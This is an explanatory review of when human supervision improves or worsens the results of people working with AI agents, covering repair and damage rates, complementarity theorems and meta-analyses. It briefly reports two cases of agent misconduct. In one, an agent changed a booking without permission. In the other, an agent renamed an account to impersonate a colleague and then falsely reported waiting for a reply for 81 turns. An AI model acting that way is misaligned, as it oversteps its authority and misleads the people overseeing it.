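# When Human Involvement Helps and When It Hurts Teams of People and Autonomous AI Agents

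## How people and agents share a task, and how the team is scored

An AI agent is a program that carries out a multi-step task on a person's behalf, choosing its own actions and performing them with tools such as a web browser, a calendar or a payment service. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text, an agent can also book the ticket, send the message or change the file. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines a fully autonomous agent as a system that completes tasks without human intervention by repeatedly perceiving, reasoning and acting.

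Developers often let a person take part in that loop. The person may answer a question, edit a plan, approve a payment or take control, and anything they do during the agent's task counts as *involvement*. An *intervention* is a single act that changes, or could change, what the agent does next. A person who can correct an agent's mistakes can also overrule its correct choices, so researchers treat the pair as a team and compare its results with what each member achieves alone.

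### One task, from instruction to result

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), an experiment on everyday assistance, includes a flight-booking task. The user asks for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning and a return flight tomorrow night, and mentions an important meeting next Wednesday.

The agent first writes a *plan*, an ordered list of steps in plain language. This plan has four main steps: search for an outbound flight, book it, search for a return flight, and book that. Each step includes the details the agent will need, such as the cities, date, time of day and passenger's name.

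*Execution* is the stage in which the agent carries out the plan. For each main step, it picks one action from a fixed list and fills in the details. The agent first searches for a flight from London to Amsterdam tomorrow morning, then books an economy seat using a flight number from the search. The last two actions do the same for the evening flight back. Both bookings are simulated.

He and colleagues class both the plan and the actions as correct, but the instruction leaves several details unclear. The user mentions a meeting next Wednesday but asks to fly tomorrow, which may be intended or a slip. The user never names a cabin, and the agent chooses economy. The user also doesn't specify a price or a London airport. Most travellers might be happy with the agent's choices, but some would not, and the agent can't tell them apart without asking.

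### Where a person can enter

The user can first get involved before any plan exists, by answering a question from the agent. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) is a Microsoft research prototype for agents that work in a web browser. Its agent first checks whether the request is clear and asks the user a question if it isn't. For the flight, it might ask whether the user means tomorrow. Answering at this point takes a few seconds, but if the misunderstanding is found after the booking, the user has to cancel the flight.

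Once the agent has written a plan, the person can edit it. He and colleagues' interface let users add, delete, or rewrite steps, or split one step in two. Splitting matters because their agent turned each main step into exactly one action. If the plan had put "book both flights" into a single step, the agent could have booked one flight and dropped the other. People can also add information that the request left out, such as that one airport is an hour closer to home.

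During execution, the person can respond to each action before it runs. In a study by He and colleagues, users saw each proposed action on a card with three buttons. They could let the action proceed, write feedback so that the agent proposed another, or replace it by choosing an action from a list and filling in the details by hand. After an action had run, a user who disliked the result could explain why and have the agent try that step again.

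Magentic-UI also lets the person take over. In an example from its developers, an employee booking a shuttle to work interrupts the agent, picks a different seat in the agent's browser window, and hands back control. The agent asks the employee to enter payment details and approve the booking. At the end, the employee can review the agent's actions to check that it booked the right shuttle.

In *HAS-Bench*, a set of tests for people and agents working together, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026) sort human involvement by what the person acts on. Clarification acts on the input to the task, feedback on the agent's output, and control on the agent's actions. Either the person or the agent can start any of the three. In their example, a traveller wants to move a reservation to the cheapest economy flights a day later, but the opening request leaves out the cabin. Working alone, the agent kept the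 original business cabin and changed the reservation without permission. When the two worked as equal partners, the agent asked about the cabin, showed the flights it had found and got permission before making the change, and the booking was correct. When the person led the work, the task also succeeded but took 50% more turns of conversation. This is a single example chosen to explain the scheme, but it shows that involvement can lengthen the conversation even when nothing goes wrong.

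### How supervising an agent differs from taking advice

Much of what researchers know about people and AI comes from simpler arrangements. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing older systems meant judging a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score. For example, a doctor looks at a scan, sees the software's reading and decides, then starts afresh with the next scan.

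An agent's steps depend on one another. If it searches for flights on the wrong date, it may then book the wrong ticket without making any new mistake, and the hotel it reserves afterwards will be wrong too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced this pattern through 95 failed runs of systems in which several agents work together. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible symptom was 67% of the run's length. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, the figures can't show how often agents fail, but they do suggest that when a person notices something odd, the cause is often a much earlier mistake. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, it would not have been enough, because the fault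 lay in a plan or policy that the agent would have followed again.

An agent's actions can also have effects that remain after the agent is reset. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would clear its mistaken belief but leave the account with the wrong name. It therefore matters that an agent consults the person before it takes an irreversible step, such as buying a ticket, while the person can still refuse. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes consulting the person afterwards as "notification rather than control".

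Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observe in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* that a person has to find an error before correcting it. To find it, the person has to read the agent's *trace*, which consists of the planned steps, descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries, references and screenshots. A trace of four actions for a flight is short, but the log of the agent that waited for Alex Turner runs to 201 events. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce such material faster than people can meaningfully review it.

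*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a summary, though quicker to read, can hide the point where the decisive action took place. "Your flights are booked" may be true and still leave out that the agent chose an airport on the far side of the city. The person also often has no answer of their own to compare it with. A doctor can read the scan independently, but someone who hands over a flight search has usually not run the search.

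### Reliance, trust, load and confidence

Researchers distinguish reliance, which is behaviour such as accepting or changing the AI's output, from trust, which is an attitude. *Over-reliance* means accepting the output when it is wrong, such as approving a booking for the wrong day. *Under-reliance* means rejecting or changing the output when it is right, such as swapping a suitable flight for one that arrives too late.

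Both terms depend on whether the output was correct, so a record of approvals alone cannot establish either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of that coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. The company, which was announcing a default with less manual review, takes this as a sign that review can become habitual. But it also says that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, in which case most of those approvals were right.

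Papers use different terms for reliance on AI. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, call it "beneficial over-reliance" when a person whose own judgement was wrong follows an AI that is right. He et al. would call that appropriate reliance.

*Calibrated trust* means trusting an output when it is right and distrusting it when it is wrong. A person can score high on this without judging the outputs at all, because someone who trusts every result of an agent that succeeds 80% of the time will be right to trust it in 80% of cases. Even a person who rightly distrusts a plan may not know how to fix it.

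*Cognitive load* is the mental effort a task demands. Researchers often measure it with the NASA-TLX questionnaire, on which people rate the mental, physical and time demands of a task, their own performance, their effort and their frustration. *Confidence* is how sure people say they are that a plan, an action or their own judgement is right. People can report high confidence and still be wrong.

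### Which baseline answers which question

Scoring the team requires defining success, which takes some thought when agents are involved. Wang and colleagues distinguish completing a task from completing it within the permitted actions. For example, an agent that books the right flights with a card it had no permission to use has completed the task, but not within those limits. The definition may also have to change if people change their minds. When participants in one of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies altered their task while the agent was working, the researchers had to alter the criteria for a correct result.

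Suppose that the rule is settled and that a person working alone gets 60% of bookings right, the agent alone gets 80%, and the two together get 75%. The person does better with the agent than without it. This is *augmentation*. Yet the team does worse than the agent would have done by itself, so it falls short of *complementary performance*, which requires the team to beat both of its members. With P, A and T for the success rates of the person, the agent and the team:

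- augmentation: T > P
- complementary performance: T > P and T > A, or, more briefly, T > max(P, A)

Some authors call complementary performance "synergy", including Campagner and colleagues, and Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024). When results vary by degree, as with price estimates, the same definition works with errors in place of success rates. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses this form, comparing the team's error with those of the person and the AI. It adds that the team's answer need not be one that either member proposed. This allowance suits agents well because an agent's plan, once edited by a person, is often one that neither would have written alone.

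Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that produced both outcomes with the same design. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, sometimes with information about the AI's accuracy, and then gave an answer. The AI gave single pieces of advice and did not act as an agent, but the scoring is the same as for teams with agents.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Team | Augmentation? | Complementary performance? |
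|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight booking (invented figures) | 60% | 80% | 75% | Yes | No |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | Yes | No |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes | Yes |

The right baseline depends on the decision. A traveller who would otherwise book the flight personally should compare the team with the person alone. The team succeeds 75% of the time and the person 60%, so the agent is worth using. A travel office that could let the agent run unattended should compare the team with the agent alone, which succeeds 80% of the time. Supervision results in five fewer successful bookings per hundred and also takes staff time. If the person instead succeeded 80% of the time and the agent 60%, a team at 75% would beat the agent by 15 points, but the office would do better still to have the person book alone.

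Some tasks cannot be left to the agent alone. Vaccaro and colleagues accept augmentation as a useful measure where legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation. If a bank requires the cardholder to confirm each payment, the 80% figure describes an arrangement that nobody can use. In other tasks, the agent cannot finish alone because it lacks a password or a passport number. Any team that finishes such a task will beat the agent, but that result is little evidence of the quality of the person's corrections. A fairer test would give the agent the missing details at the start and then measure what further involvement adds.

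The choice of baseline also limits what existing studies can show. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which pooled experiments with generative AI, found that teams on average did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two members working alone. Only 171 of its 1,955 comparisons with people alone also included a score for the AI alone. The rest can help a person decide whether to use the AI, but they can't show whether the AI would have done better without the person.

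## Complementary performance: when corrections repair more than they damage

In the invented travel office, the agent alone got 80 of 100 bookings right, and the supervised team got 75. That would happen if the supervisor corrected 8 of the agent's 20 wrong bookings but also made 13 of its 80 right bookings wrong. The 8 corrections would help, but the 13 new errors would leave the team with 5 fewer right bookings than the agent alone.

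The *repair rate*, r, is the share of the agent's wrong outputs that the person turns into right ones, here 8 of 20, or 40%. The *damage rate*, d, is the share of its right outputs that the person turns into wrong ones, here 13 of 80, or about 16%. What follows from these two rates is simple arithmetic and comes from no published study. If the agent alone is right in a share a of cases, the team keeps the right outputs that the person leaves undamaged and adds the wrong ones that the person repairs:

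T = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)r

The team beats the agent when T is greater than a, which means that (1 − a)r must be greater than ad. Rearranged, the condition is:

r/d > a/(1 − a)

The right-hand side is the number of right outputs the agent produces for every wrong one. An agent that is right 90% of the time produces nine, so the person must be more than nine times as likely to repair a wrong output as to damage a right one. Here is the same person, with r = 0.40 and d = 0.05, supervising three different agents:

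| Agent alone | Repaired, per 10,000 outputs | Damaged, per 10,000 outputs | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,600 | 300 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 400 | 450 | 0.895 |
| 0.99 | 40 | 495 | 0.9445 |

The break-even point is a = r/(r + d), or about 0.89. Above it, so few answers are wrong that corrections spoil more right answers than they repair wrong ones.

Passing this test shows only that the team beats the agent. Complementary performance also requires the team to beat the person working alone, which is easy with a strong agent. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people can improve on their unaided results simply by accepting everything a more accurate AI proposes.

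The two rates may also change as the agent improves. A better agent may make only mistakes that are hard to see, which lowers r, while a person who knows the agent is good may overrule it less often, which lowers d. The table describes a person who doesn't adapt to such improvement. According to *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, nobody can measure complementarity directly while the decisions are being made. An office can therefore work out r and d from last month's bookings, but not from the booking on the screen.

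### When some errors cost more than others

So far every error has counted the same. Let w be the average cost of the errors that the person repairs, divided by the average cost of the errors that the person introduces. Involvement then pays when w(1 − a)r > ad, or:

r/d > a/(w(1 − a))

Suppose the supervisor mostly catches payments to the wrong account, and mostly introduces errors by swapping a good hotel for a slightly worse one. If the first kind of error does five times as much harm as the second, the break-even accuracy for r = 0.40 and d = 0.05 rises from 0.89 to about 0.976. If it does ten times as much harm, the break-even accuracy is about 0.988. For an agent that is right 99% of the time, the supervisor's corrections help on balance only if each repaired error would have done more than 12 times as much harm as each introduced one.

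Agents can make expensive mistakes, but w is not always large, because supervisors can make them too. A ticket for the wrong day costs the same whether the agent or the supervisor chose the date. If the supervisor corrects seat choices and occasionally changes a correct date, w is below 1, and at w = 0.5 the break-even point falls to 0.80.

### Repairs and damage in seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues collected data from seven medical studies in which clinicians first made their own diagnosis, then saw an AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI systems, some of them simulated, gave advice and did not act as agents. But the counts record whether each of the three answers was right, which is enough to calculate r and d. Four of the studies show how the condition works:

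| Diagnosis | Clinician alone | AI alone | r | d | r/d | a/(1 − a) | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal lesions | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 7.6 | 2.7 | 0.80 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 6.1 | 4.0 | 0.84 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.10 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 0.80 |
| Knee lesions | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 3.3 | 4.1 | 0.77 |

In the knee study, radiologists repaired 66% of the AI's errors, compared with 42% in the colorectal study. They still did worse than the AI, because they repaired only 203 cases and ended up wrong in 249 that the AI had right. Most of these 249 errors came from radiologists keeping their own wrong answers rather than changing correct ones. In 238 of them, the radiologist had started with a wrong answer and kept it after seeing the AI's correct one.

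Campagner and colleagues prove a theorem that contains the same condition. For yes-or-no questions, the team beats either member exactly when it repairs more of that member's original answers than it damages. If the team always keeps an answer on which both members agree, complementary performance depends only on how it settles disagreements. The team must be right more often than wrong both when it sides with the person and when it sides with the AI. Decisions that sided with the AI met this standard in all seven studies. Decisions that sided with the clinician met it in only three, and those were the three studies with complementary performance.

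In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues suggest a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. This doesn't fit the knee study well, because its radiologists often corrected the AI. A stronger AI also raises a/(1 − a), which could explain the failures even if people behaved no differently. The seven studies weren't designed to test the idea, so they can't separate the two explanations.

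### The argument that a check can never hurt

There is an intuitive argument that adding a person can't make a team do worse than the agent would alone, because the person is free to leave the agent's output as it is and will change it only when it is wrong.

People can usually leave an agent's output unchanged, but not always. For example, a fare may expire while the agent waits for approval, making the original booking unavailable.

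The argument's weak premise is that people change only what is wrong. This sets d to zero, so the team's accuracy is a + (1 − a)r, which is never below a. But even a very small damage rate can make the team less accurate than the agent alone. With r = 0.40 and d = 0.01, this happens once the agent is right more than about 97.6% of the time.

And d is rarely zero, because a person can see the output but not whether it is correct. Suppose someone doubts half of the agent's wrong outputs and a tenth of its right ones. If the agent is right 60% of the time, they doubt 26 outputs in a hundred, 20 of which are wrong. If it is right 99% of the time, they doubt 104 outputs in a thousand, only 5 of which are wrong. The person is equally perceptive in both cases, and each doubt feels the same. If they act on every doubt, fixing 80% of the doubted wrong outputs and spoiling half of the doubted right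 ones, then r = 0.40 and d = 0.05, as in the first table. Damage can occur even when the person and the AI agree. In the colorectal study, the endoscopist and the AI both had the right answer in 6,637 cases, but the endoscopist's final decision was wrong in 173 of them.

A perfectly rational person would avoid this. They would know the agent's record and their own, and with an agent that is right 99% of the time they would mostly ignore their doubts. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, make this precise for a person who receives an AI's recommendation. For squared error and similar measures of loss, they show that the benefit over the person working alone is:

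benefit = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it

The value is never negative, because an ideal decision-maker can ignore information that doesn't help. The penalty measures how far the person's decisions fall short of the ideal, and it can be larger than the value. The same algebra works with the AI alone as the baseline, but the value is then the value of what the person knows and the AI doesn't.

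Amin and colleagues study one kind of misuse, called correlation neglect, in which people treat the AI's answer as independent of their own evidence when both rest on the same facts. In an invented example, a buyer has two independent estimates of a house's value, each with an average squared error of 1. Averaging them reduces the error to 0.50. An AI then gives an estimate that repeats the second one. The buyer mistakes it for a third independent estimate and averages all three. The second estimate now counts twice, and the squared error rises to 0.56, even though the AI said nothing false and averaging is a sensible method.

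### Errors that fall on different cases

A person can't repair a mistake they would have made themselves, unless checking leads them to a better answer. The overlap between the two members' errors therefore limits r.

In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) propose that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting a language model. Clinicians would record their diagnosis before seeing the model's, the model would work from the same information, and reviewers would note which of them was wrong in each case. In an invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8.0%, only the model in 6.0%, and both in 1.5%. The model is then wrong in 7.5% of cases, and the clinician is right in four fifths of those. The repair rate for a clinician checking the model therefore can't exceed 0.80 unless the check leads to a correct answer that neither had at first.

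If the two sets of errors were independent, they would coincide in only 0.71% of cases, less than half of the 1.5%. Difficult cases tend to be difficult for everyone. Amoei and colleagues cite a classic software engineering experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

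The audit would be hard to pass. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the level expected if errors were independent, and treating an audit as inconclusive if its margin of error includes that limit. With the error rates in their example, a pair with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Their paper doesn't report any audits.

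*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) reports measurements for a simpler task, in which people and image-recognition programs labeled 4,800 images with varying amounts of visual noise. The estimated correlation between two labelers' confidence across images was about 0.7 for two people, between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs, and only about 0.4 for a person and a program.

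In their model, combining two members who are equally good at telling the right label from the wrong ones multiplies that ability by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between them. The improvement is about 8% at a correlation of 0.7 and about 20% at 0.4. A second judge of a different kind adds more, provided that judge is good enough. Pairing a person with AlexNet, the weakest of the programs, did not always beat pairing two people.

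Two features make this study a more favourable case than supervising an agent. First, a statistical model combined each pair's answers after estimating each member's reliability from images with known labels. Second, Steyvers and colleagues tested for complementarity by comparing mixed pairs with pairs of people and pairs of programs, which differs from testing whether a pair beats each of its members alone.

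The members also gave their answers separately, and members who make different errors alone may make the same ones when one sees the other's work. Amoei and colleagues cite a trial of diagnosis in which a language model gave all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in 3% when it answered first. The figures come from a later analysis of only 58 cases. A person working with an agent usually goes second, reading a plan that already exists, and Amoei and colleagues expect the person's judgment to become less independent too.

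### Information that only one side has

Two members may make different errors because they know different things or because they process the same facts differently. Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025), in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, call these information asymmetry and capability asymmetry. In one experiment, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and participants saw its estimate and a photograph of the house that the AI never received. In another, people classified images with help from one of two AI models, one of which differed more from people in its abilities than the other did. Hemmer and colleagues report that both asymmetries increased the potential for complementarity and the gains teams achieved, and that teams reached complementary performance.

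They also distinguish two ways for a team to gain. It can pick the better of its members' answers in each case, or it can produce an answer that is better than both. A traveller who tells the agent which airport is closer to home helps the team gain in the second way. Even if the agent is better at every part of searching for flights and the traveller would have booked a worse flight alone, the plan improves once it includes that fact.

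A second source of evidence adds more when more of its information is new. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. On its own, a flag from either one means the patient has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If both flag the patient and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83.1%, which might justify starting treatment when one flag alone would not. If both had read the same X-ray, the second flag would add much less.

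A more accurate AI therefore isn't automatically a better partner, because it may have improved only at reading evidence the person already has. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) examines whether each side's decisions contain information the other hasn't used. In Amin and colleagues' model, if people keep double-counting shared evidence while AI improves, the AI alone eventually does best, however much the two sources overlap. The first table shows a similar pattern, in which a person whose habits don't change becomes a burden as the agent improves.

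### Knowing whose answer to take

Different errors and private knowledge create an opportunity, but the team still has to recognise which member is right. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi, 2022) analyses this with a model in which cases come in several types. The person and the algorithm each have an average error for each type, and the combined error lies between the two, depending on how much weight the person's judgement gets. In the paper's example, doctors and an algorithm grade disease severity for two equally common types of patient. The doctors' average error is always 0.75 grades and the algorithm's is always 0.50.

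| | Doctor's error, types 1 and 2 | Algorithm's error, types 1 and 2 | Weight on doctor, types 1 and 2 | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More weight on the worse judge | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.79 |
| More weight on the better judge | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.35, 0.65 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.53 |
| The same weights, with larger differences | 1.15, 0.35 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.25, 0.75 | 0.45 |

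Only the last team beats both of its members. The team in the middle row favours the better judge for each type, but that isn't enough, because the doctors are worse on average and still get a quarter of the weight where they are weakest.

Donahue and colleagues show that the team beats both members exactly when the weight on the person follows their relative strength closely enough. Where the algorithm is better on average, the condition is:

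(person's average error − algorithm's average error) × average weight on the person < covariance of that weight with the algorithm's relative weakness

Relative weakness here means how far the algorithm's error on a type exceeds its average error, minus the same figure for the person. The left side is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 in every row. The covariance is 0.10 in the middle row, which is too small, and 0.175 in the last row, which is large enough.

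In this model, a team therefore can't achieve complementary performance if it gives the person the same weight in every case, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every type of case. Both results depend on the assumption that the combined error lies between the members' errors, so they don't apply to the traveller who supplies a missing fact. A team can achieve complementary performance even when its members' errors are correlated. Donahue and colleagues give an example in which both members do worse on the same type of patient, but the team still beats both because the gap between their errors varies so much across types of patient.

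The repair formula also shows the value of varying the weight. Suppose that three quarters of an agent's tasks are routine and the rest are unusual, and that it gets 99% of the routine tasks and 63% of the unusual ones right, for an overall accuracy of 90%. A supervisor with r = 0.40 and d = 0.05 who checks everything lowers this to 89.5%. If the same supervisor checks only the unusual tasks, accuracy rises to about 93%, but this requires somebody to know which tasks are unusual.

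*Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) gives two key conditions for complementarity: the team members' errors differ, and each member is more accurate when more confident. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) shows that these conditions do not guarantee complementarity.

In their theorem, two or more members each give a probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. Each member is *calibrated*, meaning that when they say 70%, the answer is yes exactly 70% of the time. A fixed rule uses only these probabilities to choose a single answer, and accuracy is the share of correct answers. Peng and colleagues call a rule reliable if it is at least as accurate as the least accurate member in every possible situation. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same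 member, except possibly when another member is completely certain. (If the chosen member says exactly 50%, the rule must always give the same answer.) Any other rule, including averaging, majority vote and siding with the most confident member, will in some situation be less accurate than every member.

An example built in the same way as their proof shows how. A person and an AI judge whether 12 bookings are right, and 9 of them are. The person is certain about 7 of the right ones and gives the other five, two right and three wrong, a 40% chance of being right. The AI is certain about the two right ones that the person was unsure about and gives the remaining ten a 70% chance. Both are calibrated. The person rejects the five unsure bookings and judges 10 of the 12 correctly, while the AI accepts everything and judges 9 correctly. A rule that averages their probabilities gives the three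 wrong bookings a 55% chance, so it accepts them and also judges 9 correctly. Over 24 bookings, with the roles reversed for the second 12, the person and the AI each judge 19 correctly, and the averaging rule judges 18 correctly.

Yet a perfect rule exists. The booking is wrong whenever one member says 40% and the other says 70%. Neither member's record alone would reveal this, but a joint record of their judgements on the same bookings, with the outcomes, would. Peng and colleagues identify joint records and independent judgements as ways around the theorem. The theorem shows that calibrated confidence can't guarantee complementary performance, not that such performance is impossible or even unusual. It covers yes-or-no answers scored as right or wrong. Peng and colleagues leave open whether it extends to questions with more than two answers, and an agent's plan is even further from the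 yes-or-no setting.

The exception for certainty suggests letting the agent decide by default and having the person overrule it only when certain. A calibrated person is never wrong when certain, so these corrections would do no damage. For example, a traveller who knows that the meeting is on Wednesday can safely correct a ticket for Thursday, but one who only feels that the fare looks high could be wrong.

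## What pooled experiments show about people combined with AI

The repair and damage rates show what a team needs to beat both of its members, but not how often real teams do. A single experiment cannot establish that, because its result depends on its task, participants and AI. A *meta-analysis* collects many experiments on the same question, converts their results to a common scale, and estimates the average effect and how much it varies.

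### Putting different experiments on one scale

Experiments measure performance in different ways, such as the share of images people label correctly, the error in a price estimate, or marks out of seven for a summary. *Hedges' g* makes these results comparable by dividing the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Suppose people working alone get 60% of bookings right on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and people with an AI get 65%. The difference is half a standard deviation, so *g* is about 0.5. The formula also corrects for small experiments, which would otherwise overstate the effect.

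By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Where lower scores are better, as with errors or completion times, researchers reverse the sign so that a positive g always means the team did better. A medium effect may still matter little in practice. If scores had a standard deviation of only 2 points, a gain of 1 point would give a g of 0.5.

An experiment often produces several results, such as when it compares three versions of an AI with the same group of people working alone. If that group happens to do badly, all three versions will look good. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis therefore used a three-level model, which separates chance variation in each result, variation between results from the same experiment, and variation between experiments. The model assumes that the true effect differs between experiments, so the pooled g is an average of many true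 effects.

### When the person is stronger and when the AI is

For the 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the team. Their initial search found 5,126 papers. The 74 that qualified contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes.

On average, teams of a person and an AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but better than the person alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.64 means the average person with an AI does better than about 74% of people without one.

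| Comparisons | Number | Team against the better member | Team against the person | Team against the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| Person better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 2.20 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 1.07 |

Each column comes from a separate model, so the row for stronger people shows both 0.46 and 0.40 for the same comparison.

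Teams gained when the person was the stronger member and lost when the AI was. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust the AI. Another possible explanation is that the break-even condition is harder to meet with a stronger AI. The pooled scores aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart.

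The overall average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was stronger in 249 of the 370 comparisons. The average effect was −0.54 in those comparisons and 0.46 in the other 121. Weighting the two effects by the number of comparisons gives −0.21, close to the published −0.23. If the two groups were the same size, the same rough calculation would give −0.04, or almost no loss.

Teams also did significantly better in creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as text or computer code, than in decision tasks, where they choose from a set of options or give a number. However, the gain of 0.19 in creation tasks was not clearly different from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work often combines a part that needs human insight with routine work that an AI can do. But teams in creation tasks also beat the AI alone by a wide margin, 1.07, which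 suggests that the AI of those years was weak at such tasks. The relative ability of people and AI may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of task type.

Results also varied with the type of data, the type of AI and the year of publication. The average effect of combining people with AI, compared with the better of the two working alone, rose from −0.56 in papers from 2020 to 0.11 in papers from the first half of 2023. Results did not differ significantly with the participants' expertise, or with whether the AI explained its answers or showed its confidence.

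### Spotting fake hotel reviews

A team of people and AI can score higher than people alone but lower than the AI alone. In the fake-review experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), people alone scored 55%, the team 69% and the AI 73%. The researchers gave online workers 30 reviews of Chicago hotels each, some from sites such as TripAdvisor and the rest by writers who had never stayed at the hotel. They assigned 25 people to each of three groups. One group worked alone, another saw the AI's verdict on every review, and the third saw the verdicts plus a warning on ten of the reviews that stated how accurate the AI was on reviews of that type.

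The AI was a mock-up with fixed accuracy. It was right on 19 of 20 ordinary reviews, 2 of 5 very short ones, and 1 of 5 with more than three exclamation marks. Overall, it was right on 22 of 30, or 73%, although the researchers had told participants it was 90% accurate. The team's 69% appears to be the result for the group that saw warnings, whose estimated gain over people working alone was between 6 and 22 points. People who saw only the verdicts did not do significantly better than people working alone.

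Participants who saw the warnings could have beaten the AI without reading a single review. Each review is either real or fake, so reversing the verdicts of an AI that is right 20% of the time gives the right answer 80% of the time. Someone who accepted the AI's verdict on the 20 ordinary reviews and reversed it on the ten with warnings would have scored 26 out of 30, or 87%. Participants didn't do this, and those with warnings did no better on the ten reviews than the other groups did. Their gain came mainly from the ordinary reviews, where they followed the AI more often.

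Cabrera and colleagues used the same design for bird photographs, where people were more accurate than the AI and the team beat both. People could tell two similar woodpeckers apart by themselves, but they did so less accurately when they saw only the AI's answer. When warned that the AI confused the two species, they had the skill to act on the warning, and their accuracy recovered.

This fits the idea that stronger people know when to overrule an AI, but a third task, classifying satellite images, fits it less well. People working alone scored around 90%, far above the AI, yet the three groups did not differ significantly, so a stronger person did not guarantee a gain. This may be because a score of 90% leaves little room for improvement.

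### An automated update for generative AI

The AI in most of these experiments predates today's language models. *AutoAnalysis*, the October 2026 meta-analysis, covers only generative AI and excludes mock-ups, so the fake-review study would not qualify. It also differs in using AI agents to search for studies, select them and extract their data, and to repeat the process on a schedule.

Vaccaro and colleagues began in June 2026 with a keyword search of two databases and the studies covered by twelve earlier reviews, which gave 1,759 records. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, come from a peer-reviewed venue, and measure performance both for people alone and for people with the AI. For every paper that qualified, an agent found the papers it cited and the papers that cited it, then repeated this with the qualifying papers from each round. This produced 15,495 records. An agent read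 the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another agent looked for the full texts and kept 420 papers, from which it extracted average scores, standard deviations, numbers of participants and features of each experiment.

Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. They also had an agent built on a different family of models re-examine 30 papers per stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full texts. The full-text disagreements arose because it couldn't open the paper. It found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but with only 30 papers checked, nearly 10% of all papers could still contain such errors. The researchers also warn that different models may make similar mistakes, and that larger audits are needed to estimate how many eligible papers the agents missed.

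The results resemble those of 2024, even though the two collections share almost no studies:

| | Older meta-analysis (2024) | Automated meta-analysis (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Team against the person | 0.64, from 370 effect sizes | 0.53, from 1,955 effect sizes |
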